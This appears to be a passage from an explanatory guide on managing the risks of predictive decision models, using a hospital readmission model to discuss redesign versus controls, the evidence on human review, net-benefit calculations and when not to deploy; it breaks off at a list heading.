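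The studies suggest dividing the 96 hours between separate teams and different methods. The hospital could form two teams of four with different backgrounds, each meeting separately four times, which would take 48 hours. A three-hour session of premortems with all eight people would take another 24. That leaves 24 hours for reading incident reports before the first meeting and for talking to former patients, including some whom the model would have scored low.

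No study has compared this plan with the usual one, and none of the hospital studies measured whether patients came to less harm after an FMEA. The effect of an FMEA is hard to isolate because hospitals change many things at once. The hospital can at least collect better evidence about its own list by recording the date of each entry and the method that produced it. A year after launch, it can then check how many of the failures that occurred were on the list and which methods had found them.

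## When is redesign enough, and when are controls needed?

For each failure on its list, the hospital can remove the cause through redesign, or leave the cause in place and add a control that detects, limits or corrects the failure. Controls are often quicker to add. Asking a clinician to check the scores takes one email, while changing what the model predicts requires new data and a new model. Safety engineers still consider redesign first.

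### The order of measures

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a guide from Britain's national standards body, gives the order in which a manufacturer should consider its options:

1. Make the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot occur.
2. If that is impossible, add protective measures, such as covers, barriers or alarms, that make harm less likely or less severe.
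3. If the risk is still too high, give users information, such as warnings, instructions or training.

A device that is safe to use only once illustrates the reason for the order. A manufacturer can build it so that nobody can use it twice, or print a warning on it. The safe design works even when a nurse is tired or new to the job, while the warning works only if every nurse reads, remembers and follows it. Protective measures depend less on users' memories than warnings do, but a cover can break and people can ignore an alarm.

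The hospital has the same choice when a patient joins the readmission programme and loses a better follow-up appointment. It could change its booking system so that joining the programme never cancels an appointment. It could add an alert that appears when someone cancels one. Or it could email the outpatient clinic and ask staff not to cancel these appointments, but staff hired later won't have seen the email.

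Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer must then check that each measure is in place and works, estimate the risk again, and make sure the measure has not created new risks. If the remaining risk is unacceptable and further measures are impractical, the manufacturer can weigh that risk against the benefits or restrict the intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients.

A lender doesn't have to follow a medical standard, but the reasoning applies to any model, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act uses much the same order. ISO (2026) published guidance in June on applying the standard to devices that use machine learning. The final draft adds no new requirements, but ISO does advise manufacturers to set the criteria for accepting a model at the start of development, so that test results don't influence them. For example, a hospital that has already seen an AUC of 0.74 may be tempted to decide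 that 0.74 is enough.

### A remedy for each failure

Most of the failures below come from the hospital's FMEA and STPA:

| Failure | Remedy | Does it remove the cause? | New failure it can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with a low score becomes seriously ill at home | New target: serious illness or death anywhere, instead of a return to this hospital | Yes, as far as the new records are complete | Patients who rarely see a doctor still look healthy |
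| A flagged patient loses a better appointment | Different action: the patient gets the programme as well as the appointment | Yes | The clinic fills up and other patients wait longer |
| Scores depend on the hour of a blood test, and the laboratory changes its routine | Dropped input | Yes, unless related inputs carry the same pattern | Scores become less accurate, and some high-risk patients fall below 20% |
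| A new clinic takes over the frailest patients, whose scores are now too high | Narrower population: no scores for the clinic's patients | It removes the wrong scores | The hospital and the clinic each assume that the other is following up |
| The score is too low because earlier admissions were at another hospital | Abstention: no score when the patient's history is missing | No, it limits the effect | Staff read "no score" as "low risk" |
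| Staff swap two patients' records | Human review: a nurse goes through the history with the patient | No, it limits the effect | After months without an error, the nurse stops looking closely |
| A coding mistake halves every score | Monitoring with a preset stopping point: suspend the model if it produces fewer than 20 offers in a week | No, it limits the effect | A false alarm leaves everyone without an offer |
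| Offers come too late because nobody reads the scores at weekends | Staged release: two wards first, and the others only if offers arrive on time | No, but fewer patients are affected | The first wards have the keenest staff, so the problem appears only later |
| The model misses a patient for a reason nobody foresaw | Appeal: patients and family doctors can ask for a place | No, it limits the effect | Confident patients ask, and places go to them instead of sicker people |

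Redesign is enough when the hospital knows the cause of a failure and can change it. The hospital needs controls for errors that happen one at a time, such as swapped records, and for changes it learns about only afterward. It also needs controls for failures missing from the list. Staged release and appeals are especially useful for these, because neither requires the team to have predicted them.

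Redesign can also leave part of a problem unsolved. Changing the label in the cost-based health algorithm reduced the racial disparity but did not eliminate it. Dropping inputs also usually lowers accuracy. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues trained models to predict how people would behave in a lending game. Leaving out gender and nationality lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only 528 people and no separate test set, but a lender should expect some loss of accuracy and find out whom it affects.

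The stopping point in the table can work well and still let some harm through. Suppose the hospital discharges 230 patients a week. The model should then produce about 35 offers, or about 12 if a coding mistake halves the scores. A lower limit of 20 offers a week would almost certainly expose the mistake within the first week and would rarely trigger by chance. By then, about 7 patients who will return to hospital would have gone home without an offer. Monitoring AUC instead of the number of offers would not reveal this mistake.

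### From hazards to controllers

A table like this one depends on the team thinking of a suitable remedy for each row. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner suggest a way to generate options, using STPA. Once the team has turned its hazards into constraints, it gives every constraint it wants to enforce at least one controller, which may be software, a person or a procedure. A controller can do one of four things:

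- prevent the hazard
- make the hazard less likely
- make it less likely that the hazard leads to a loss
- make the loss less severe

One hazard with the readmission model is that a high-risk patient goes home without effective follow-up care. A booking system that will not complete a high-risk patient's discharge without an appointment would prevent the hazard. Showing clinicians the estimated risk as well as the flag would make it less likely. If a patient still goes home without that care, a phone number to call about worrying symptoms might stop the illness from becoming an emergency, and a fast route back to the ward could make an emergency less serious.

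The team then treats each controller as something that can fail, and looks for its unsafe control actions. Hong and colleagues tried this on an app that recommends hiking trails. They had planned a dashboard for monitoring the app, but they found that nothing ensured anyone would look at it regularly, or keep looking after too many notifications. They added automatic alerts, a process for removing false alarms, and a person responsible for checking in with the operator every month.

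That is a real improvement on paper, but nobody built the system to test it. The method also produces a lot of material. With help from a language model, the researchers listed 1,159 hazards, merged them into 50, and found 10 to 15 possible designs for each, but they pursued only three hazards. One of these was that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", which already assumes that the remedy is a dashboard. A team that describes hazards this way will tend to choose the controls it already had in mind.

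### How much harm is left?

Suppose a failure would harm 30 patients in every 1,000, and reviewers catch 60% of the cases in time. The failure still harms 30 × (1 − 0.6) = 12 patients in every 1,000.

The 60% must be the share of errors that reviewers correct, not just notice. If they notice 75% of the errors but change the decision in only 80% of those cases, they correct 60%. Reviewers may also overrule decisions that were right. If this harms 1% of the other 970 patients, it adds about 10 people, bringing the total harmed to about 22.

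Teams often add a second control and estimate the combined effect by multiplying the miss rates. If the second control also catches 60% of errors, the estimate is 30 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 5 patients. This is correct only if the two controls miss errors independently. Suppose ward clinicians review every score, and the hospital adds an automatic warning about unusual scores that goes to the same clinicians. Both controls will then fail on the same days, when the clinicians are too busy to review scores properly or read warnings.

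The formula for default correlation works here as well, with missed errors in place of defaults. If each control misses a share *m* of the errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

| Correlation between misses | Share that both controls miss | Patients still harmed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 8 |
| 1 | 40% | 12 |

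In the last row, the second control adds nothing. To get close to the first row, the hospital would need a control that relies on a different person and different information. For example, a nurse from the programme could phone a sample of unflagged patients a week after they go home.

### Why is human review so popular?

Human review is easy to announce, and the law often requires it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as the EU's data protection law does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and the remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

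Green argues that there is no good evidence that it helps to ban solely automated decisions, let people override the model, or require "meaningful" human oversight. An organisation can get around a ban by having someone click "approve". Letting people override the model often makes decisions worse. For example, US judges override recommendations to release defendants, and do so more harshly for Black defendants than for White ones with the same score. No policy defines "meaningful", but the policy documents suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree with the model, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. In the studies that Green cites, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and neither training nor explicit instructions to check the recommendations stopped people from relying on them too much.

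Organisations usually adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green also objects that review gives organisations an excuse to use bad models and someone to blame when the models fail. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks that if an agency trusts a model only with frequent overrides, it should improve the model or stop using it. Before adopting a model, an agency should have to show evidence that its proposed form of review works.

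The same problems affect appeals. People can appeal only after the decision has harmed them, and only if they know they can challenge it and have the means to do so. The appeal then ends with another human reviewer. At the hospital, a patient who has never heard of the programme will not appeal against being left out of it.

Much of this evidence concerns whether people improve a model's predictions, so it is less informative about failures that are not prediction errors. A clinician who cannot improve on a 30% score may still notice that the patient has lost an appointment. Green also wrote before most of the trials and experiments described below, and their results do not all agree.

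### Do reviewers notice when the model is wrong?

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to decide whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. After each decision, the doctors immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

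They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. In a group of 30, this difference would mean about five fewer recoveries. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both.

The doctors' mistake is understandable because their own decisions made the label look right. They treated fewer "less sensitive" patients, so only about 48% of that group would have recovered, compared with 65% of the other group. To see the error, they needed to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

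That excuse does not apply to the second experiment, in which 118 doctors used a drug that had no effect. Patients had a 70% chance of recovery with or without it, whatever their label. The doctors still treated 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 and 47, when the correct answer was zero. In practice, doctors would know more about their patients, and Vinas and colleagues point out that it can be sensible to defer to a classification system when one knows nothing about a disease. But the results give reason to doubt any plan that relies on clinicians to discover from experience that a score is wrong.

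Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 80% and 20% correctly. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a good commercial product would be, so the figures show how strongly a suggestion can sway people but are not an estimate of error rates in a real clinic.

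Reviewers can also fail without trusting the model much. Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,411 bank and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job. Some worked alone, some had advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and some had advice from a model that did not. The researchers told the last two groups which model they had, and warned those whose model used gender and nationality that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

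Participants followed the two models equally often. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed the overall result. Participants working alone slightly favoured women, but with the discriminatory model they favoured men and became biased against Italian applicants. With the model that excluded gender and nationality, the gender gap disappeared but bias by nationality remained. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

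A warning may still be worth giving. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 175 students classified invented tissue samples with help from an AI. Some heard that it was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some heard nothing. Students warned about errors adopted less of the AI's bias. The bankers' warning was about discrimination instead of error, and the bankers may have had preferences of their own, so both results can be right. Neither result suggests that a hospital could rely on a warning alone.

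Sending only doubtful cases to people saves time and directs their attention to where the model is weakest, but seeing the model's answers may not help them much on the cases it gets wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 doubtful cases from a test of an AI model's answers, 76 of which the model got wrong. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right but by only 5 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. If the readmission model abstains on an unfamiliar patient, the clinician should probably not see a provisional score.

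### Where does review help?

The best evidence in favour comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 cases, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20, based on past records, that predicted whether the child would later go into foster care. The teams could ignore the score.

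Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams did not carry out more investigations overall. They also did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and could think about what had changed and whether a visit would help. They also knew what the caller had just reported, which was not in the model's data.

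Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no sign that racial disparities grew.

However, both trials compared people with a model to people without one, so they show that a model can improve human decisions, not that people catch a model's mistakes. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the model would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because letting the model decide was neither legal nor practical.

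Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) come closer to testing whether people catch mistakes. They studied a child-welfare tool that showed call workers some incorrect scores because of a glitch. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. Racial and socioeconomic disparities were also much smaller than they would have been if the tool had decided alone.

Reviewers probably do best when they have useful information that the model lacks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Those judges seemed better at picking out what mattered from the additional information in a case. It also helps if reviewers can check an answer directly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met a set of legal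 requirements, with help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. They could compare each requirement with the case documents, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Reviewers can't check a prediction this way, such as whether a patient will be back in hospital next month, because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

For the readmission model, the hospital should therefore ask clinicians about things they can find out, such as whether the patient lives alone, understands their medicines and still has an appointment. Before they see the score, clinicians could also write down whether they would offer support, since Green cites evidence that making a preliminary decision can improve the result.

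The hospital also has to decide which cases clinicians review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If clinicians review only the 150 flagged patients, they will miss all 40 patients who will return without having had an offer. Reviewing all 850 unflagged patients would take more than 28 hours at two minutes each. Reviewing only the 250 who score 10% would take just over eight hours and include 25 of the 40.

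Even good reviewers cannot correct for a model that predicts the wrong outcome if they rely on the same records as the model. Doctors' review did little to correct the health algorithm.

### When is a control good enough?

A control is sufficient only if someone has tested it on the failure it is meant to stop and a specific person is required to act on what it finds. The first condition follows from the checks in ISO 14971. Even if a rota shows that a nurse reviews patients' histories, a test is needed to find out whether the nurse notices a swapped record.

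The hospital could run that test on old cases by swapping some records, mixing them with ordinary ones, and asking nurses to review them all with volunteers playing the patients. If the nurses catch 12 of 20 swaps, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If 30 patients would be harmed without the control, between 6 and 19 would still be harmed with it. If the nurses catch 60 of 100 swaps, that range narrows to between 9 and 15.

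The test should also count the errors that review introduces. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then checking for changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. If reviewers introduce as many errors as they correct, review doesn't reduce the total number of errors.

To meet the second condition, the hospital needs to write down who must act, on what evidence and how quickly. For example, if the model makes fewer than 20 offers in a week, the head of the discharge team might have to suspend it the same day, without asking the managers who commissioned it. The wards would return to their old way of choosing patients. The hospital can rehearse this before launch by feeding halved scores into a copy of the system on a Friday afternoon and checking whether anyone switches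 it off.

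## When is not deploying the model the right choice?

Some failures remain after a team has made every redesign and added every control it can. The hospital then has to decide whether to use the readmission model at all. The NIST framework treats this decision as a separate step, while the US bank guidance leaves it open.

If the hospital drops the model, someone still has to choose who gets support. Ward nurses could keep using their judgement, or managers could write a simple rule, such as offering the programme to everyone who had an emergency admission in the past year. The hospital could also spend the model's budget on more places in the programme. The model is worth using only if patients do better with it than under the best of these alternatives.

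### Does the model beat the alternatives?

Net benefit puts the options on one scale. Suppose that out of *n* people, a model correctly flags TP (true positives) and wrongly flags FP (false positives). At a threshold *t*,

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The last factor is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a hit. At the hospital's 20% threshold, this ratio is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, because the hospital is willing to make four unnecessary offers to reach one patient who would return. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares the calculation to working out the profit of an importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, with the threshold setting the exchange rate.

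Suppose the hospital tests the simple rule on its old records, and the rule selects 150 patients, 50 of whom returned. For every 1,000 patients, the options then look like this:

| Option | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Support everyone | 100 | 900 | −0.125 |
| Simple rule | 50 | 100 | 0.025 |
| Model, as reviewed | 60 | 90 | 0.0375 |
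| Model, with 50 more false alarms | 60 | 140 | 0.025 |
| Model, with every score halved by mistake | 30 | 20 | 0.025 |
| Model, after a severe shift | 40 | 200 | −0.01 |

The unit is true positives, so the reviewed model is as good as a method that reaches 37.5 returning patients per 1,000 with no unnecessary offers. It is only slightly better than the simple rule, and 50 extra false alarms would erase the difference. In the last row, the model still identifies 40 patients who need support, but the hospital would do better with no model and no programme.

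A model's AUC doesn't show whether deploying it would improve decisions. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues tested a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC among 894 women was 0.91. At a 10% threshold for advanced surgery, its net benefit was 0.44, but operating on all the women would have had a net benefit of about 0.43. Nearly half of them had cancer, so at such a low threshold there was little to gain from using the model to choose who had surgery. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate cancer model that would be far more useful, despite an AUC of only 0.79. Its benefit would be equivalent to avoiding 39 of every 100 biopsies without missing a serious cancer.

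People disagree about thresholds, so a team should repeat the calculation over a reasonable range. For the ovarian model, clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. Over the same range, the readmission model does better than supporting everyone or no one. It scores 0.068 at 5%, compared with 0.053 for supporting everyone, and 0.017 at 40%, compared with 0 for supporting no one. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) defines a model as "clinically harmful" if it falls below the better of these two baselines at any threshold. This definition is strict, and in practice a threshold that nobody would use shouldn't count.

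Running a model also takes resources. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking for the largest number of patients one would put through a perfect model to find one true case, then subtracting one divided by that number from the model's net benefit. If the readmission model needed a long nurse interview, and the hospital would accept at most 80 interviews per case found, the deduction would be 1/80, or 0.0125, which is the model's entire lead over the simple rule.

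### What net benefit leaves out

Net benefit counts the people a model flags correctly, whether or not the programme helps them. The programme's effect influences net benefit only through the choice of threshold. Suppose the hospital chose 20% because it believes the programme prevents half of all readmissions, and an offer costs as much as a tenth of a readmission. For a patient with a 20% risk, the programme would then prevent a tenth of a readmission on average, which just covers the cost of the offer. If the programme prevents only a tenth of readmissions, the 150 offers prevent 6 readmissions and cost as much as 15. The hospital should then offer the programme to nobody, but the model's net benefit at the 20% threshold is still 0.0375.

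*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* also points out that options with the same net benefit can treat people very differently. Three rows of the table have a net benefit of 0.025, but they reach 60, 50 and 30 of the 100 patients who would return. Net benefit would also be the same if everyone the model missed came from one neighbourhood.

Some harms should not be included in such a calculation. Under the formula, a court that used a 20% threshold to decide whom to detain would be accepting the detention of four people who would have committed no crime in order to detain one who would have. Anyone who believes that people have a right not to be locked up for a crime they were never going to commit will reject that ratio and any other. The team has to decide whether such a right is at stake before it calculates anything.

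### The case against predicting individual futures

A team that relies on net benefit treats a model as acceptable if the figures are good enough. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) starts from the opposite presumption. It defines "predictive optimization" as the use of machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and make decisions about them based on those predictions. An example is a college admissions system that selects the applicants with the best predicted first-year grades. The definition excludes fixed test-score cut-offs, which use no machine learning, and systems that rank whole schools instead of applicants.

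The researchers went through 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible applications, and studied eight in detail. These included COMPAS, the cost-based health algorithm, and a tool that screens reports of child abuse. They raise seven objections, most of which earlier sections have met one at a time:

| Objection | Example | How far a team can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A higher bail, set because of a high risk score, can make reoffending more likely | Compare outcomes with and without the action, ideally in a trial |
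| The recorded outcome is not what matters | A salesperson with excellent figures may be rude to customers and colleagues | Change the label, if a better one exists |
| The data do not match the setting | In some places that use one US pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's data, so courts detain too many people | Recalibrate on local cases |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs does about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 | Use the simple formula, though it will not be very accurate either |
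| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS wrongly flags more Black defendants | Decide openly which disparity to accept |
| People cannot contest the decision | Families did not know that a glitch had changed their scores in the child-abuse tool | Explain decisions and pay staff to review appeals |
| People adapt to the model | Ranking kidney patients by the years a transplant would add rewards those whose kidneys fail young | Avoid inputs that people can change without changing the outcome |

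Wang and colleagues argue that developers cannot fix these problems without losing what makes the approach attractive. The right-hand column partly supports this argument. Most objections have some remedy, but the remedies require trials, local data or staff time, while developers sell these systems as a way to save time and money.

"Against Predictive Optimization" argues that systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future should be considered illegitimate by default. An organisation that wants to use one must show how it avoids the seven flaws the paper identifies, so that critics don't have to prove harm repeatedly. At a minimum, the system must achieve the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise. The paper calls for more scrutiny when a public body makes the decision, people can't go elsewhere, the consequences are severe, or the system imposes burdens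 rather than offering opportunities. It has little objection to a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday.

The evidence is weaker than the conclusion. The researchers report support for all seven objections in all eight cases, but they call it partial or circumstantial in more than half of the 56 combinations. Some of that support comes from similar systems or from their own reasoning. Finding a flaw also doesn't show how much harm it does, or whether the old way of deciding has the same flaw. For example, judges make unequal errors too, and people learn to game written rules.

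Wang and colleagues accept part of this point. They write that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. So they too compare the model with its alternatives, and they differ from its defenders mainly over who must make that comparison and whether to deploy the model if nobody does.

### Rules, lotteries and hip replacements

One alternative Wang and colleagues recommend is sorting people into broad categories. When Covid vaccines were scarce, US authorities gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people, rather than ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. This took account of risk, since age predicts it well, and of what society owed people who had put themselves in danger. People could understand the categories, argue about them, and work out roughly when their turn would come.

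Another alternative is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. In the readmission programme, a lottery among patients who qualify under the simple rule would also let the hospital find out whether the programme works, because the patients who aren't drawn form a fair comparison group.

The dispute is clearest over hip and knee replacements. In 2015 Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer argued that some decisions need only a prediction, just as deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a weather forecast. They proposed predicting which patients would die within a year of a joint replacement, too soon to benefit much. They estimated that moving operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to healthier patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year.

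Wang and colleagues object that almost four people would wrongly lose an operation for each futile one avoided. But this count leaves out the roughly 49,000 other patients who would get those operations. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much each group gains from a new joint. A prediction of death does not measure that, so Wang and colleagues are right that the decision needs more than a forecast.

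### Asking whether any model is appropriate

An organisation that accepts the burden of proof still needs to know what to prove. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, criticise ethics checklists for asking whether a team has completed every step before release. That question assumes that the release will happen, an attitude they call "deploy by default". They sketch a protocol around a different question, which is whether a model is appropriate in this setting at all. It has five parts:

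1. Describe the decision, its goals, and the decisions that come before and after it.
2. Check whether the recorded outcome measures what the organisation cares about (construct validity).
3. Give evidence that each input is plausibly related to that outcome (internal validity).
4. Compare the people in the data with the people the model will score (external validity).
5. State what the model is supposed to add, and weigh that against the problems found.

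The most useful exercise is in the second part, where the team members imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future, write down the questions they would ask it, and compare these with the data they have. In Coston and colleagues' example, a child welfare agency would ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Its records show only whether someone reports the family again or the agency later removes the child from home. People are more likely to report poor families and families of colour, whatever the true risk, and removals appear in the records only if the agency investigated the family.

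The readmission team would probably want to know how likely a patient is to become seriously ill next month if they offer support, and how likely if they don't. The model instead estimates whether the patient would come back to this hospital as an emergency, based on patients who never had the programme. A team could notice this mismatch in an afternoon, before anyone has trained a model.

Coston and colleagues present only an outline of a protocol, which they had not yet tested with practitioners. They acknowledge that no dataset matches its use perfectly and that the size of the mismatch matters. But they do not say how large is too large, so a team that wants the model could answer every question honestly and still deploy it. To prevent this, the team could decide beforehand which answers would stop the project. For example, it might stop if it can't find out what happened to former patients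 who never came back.

### The long record of formulas against experts

The case for using models begins with how badly people predict. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of parole in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age and whether a prisoner had ever held a job, and gave each man one point for every factor in his favour. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

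Burgess then compared the points with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted that a man would keep to his parole, and the points were right 86% of the time. When they predicted a violation, the psychiatrists were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the points 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the points gave a prediction for everyone.

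The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such studies in a 1954 book, and later reviews support his findings. In a 2000 review of 136 comparisons, the formula was clearly better in 46%, by about five percentage points or more, and the two were close in 48%. Clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, statistical methods did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

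Recht accepts these results but thinks they largely follow from the rules of the comparison. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them return. Someone who sees only the records can't tell the 30 from the 70. If the penalty for a prediction *p* is its squared error, the total for the group is 30(1 − *p*)² + 70*p*², which is smallest when *p* is 30%. The best prediction may differ under other scoring rules, but it always depends only on the share of the group who return. A formula estimates that share from past cases. A clinician who gives identical patients different scores is bound to do worse on average than someone who knows the share.

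A clinician can predict better than a statistical table by knowing something that is not in the records. In Meehl's example, the table predicts that a professor will go to the cinema this Friday because he goes on 90% of Fridays, but the clinician knows he has a broken leg. Meehl argued that one can count how often an expert's exceptions to the table turn out to be right, and ignore the expert if the table does better. Recht agrees that this is enough for anyone who cares only about averages. A doctor or a judge may also consider benefits to one person that a count of correct predictions leaves out.

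The record is strong evidence against leaving yes-or-no predictions to unaided judgement, but much weaker evidence for a complex model, because a list of 21 points that anyone can add up also beat or matched the psychiatrists. The hospital's simple rule is a formula too. These studies compare predictions, so they don't show that anyone chose the right outcome to predict or had a good response to it. Recht adds that formulas go out of date within years, and that professionals who defer to them can lose their skill.

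### What does it cost to say no?

Rejecting a model leaves the existing way of making decisions in place, and this has rarely been validated. Wang and colleagues describe human judgement as inconsistent, costly and biased. One of the eight tools they criticise is similar to the risk score in Grimon and Mills's child-protection trial. Most of their objections could probably apply to that score too, yet children seem to have been safer with it. One difference is that the social workers treated the score as advice, and Wang and colleagues say their criticism is weaker where a score is only one factor among several.

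Delay can also do harm, depending on what happens in the meantime. Suppose the readmission programme prevents half of all readmissions among the people it supports. Over six months the hospital discharges about 6,000 patients, and with the model it would prevent about 180 readmissions. If nobody gets support while the team tests the model, the delay leads to 180 avoidable readmissions. That number falls to 30 if the hospital uses the simple rule during testing, because the rule prevents the other 150.

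More data can also arrive too late to be useful. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) studies a planner who has a fixed number of places and learns more about each person over time. In a school of 100 pupils, for example, 20 might have a 50% chance of dropping out each term and the other 80 a 5% chance. After two terms the school would know much more about everyone, but only about 5 of the 20 would still be enrolled. The paper shows that the ranking of those who remain can also get worse, because the people easiest to identify have left. Greater inequality in risk, or a larger budget, favours acting sooner.

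They prove that there is a point after which waiting cannot help. If there are places for a tenth of the population, their formula puts this point within the planning period only when the period has at least 17 steps, so it is of little use for a school with a few terms. In their simulations, some based on US dropout data, larger budgets still favoured earlier action. They caution that their results are not a recommendation to act early or late in any particular case.

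Their model also assumes that help never harms anyone who gets it. It is therefore a good argument for giving useful help early based on rough information, which a simple rule can provide, but not for deploying a model that might send people with asthma home.

### A better model or more places?

Even a model that beats judgement may be a poor use of money. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, consider an agency that can check only some of the people who might need help. It can pay for better predictions or for more checks. They compare the two with a prediction-access ratio:

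ratio = extra people in need found by checking more people ÷ extra people in need found by predicting better

If the ratio is 2, the agency should pay for more checks unless they cost more than twice as much as the improvement in prediction.

In a study of records from about 275,000 German jobseekers, a model explained only 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for social outcomes. If an employment office checked the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment, it would find 28% of those who went on to be out of work for more than a year. If it checked 25%, it would find 56%. At this level of accuracy, checking another 10% of jobseekers generally found more of the long-term unemployed than improving the model by ten points.

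A decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper found 1% to 8% fewer of the people in need than the complex model did, depending on how many people the office could check. An office could make up the difference by checking a few more people, and its caseworkers could explain the tree to the people they check.

An office that picks jobseekers at random and can check at least a tenth of them would still gain more from some prediction than from extra capacity. The results therefore support introducing a basic model or rule first, then adding capacity.

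The researchers also assume that checking someone who does not need help does no harm, but in the hospital's programme each unnecessary offer takes up a nurse's time. Extending the offer to the 250 patients who score 10% would reach 25 more people who would return, but net benefit would fall from 0.0375 to about 0.006. Adding places is worthwhile for the hospital only while some patients above the threshold still go without one.

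### Refuse the model, or try it on a small scale?

The arguments against deployment are strongest under these conditions:

- **The model does not beat current practice or a simple rule** at the thresholds people would really use, or a plausible shift would wipe out its lead. Its net benefit over the alternative is then zero or negative.
- **No available record comes close to the question the team would ask an oracle**, and the team can't collect a better one. Tests against the wrong outcome cannot show that the model is good enough.
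- **Nobody has a response that works.** Net benefit can look healthy in this case because it takes the value of the response for granted.
- **A wrong flag takes away something people have a right to**, and they can neither go elsewhere nor mount an effective challenge. Accuracy on average does not answer that objection.
- **The same money would help more people if it paid for more places**, as it often would for the German jobseekers.

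Other conditions favour a limited trial:

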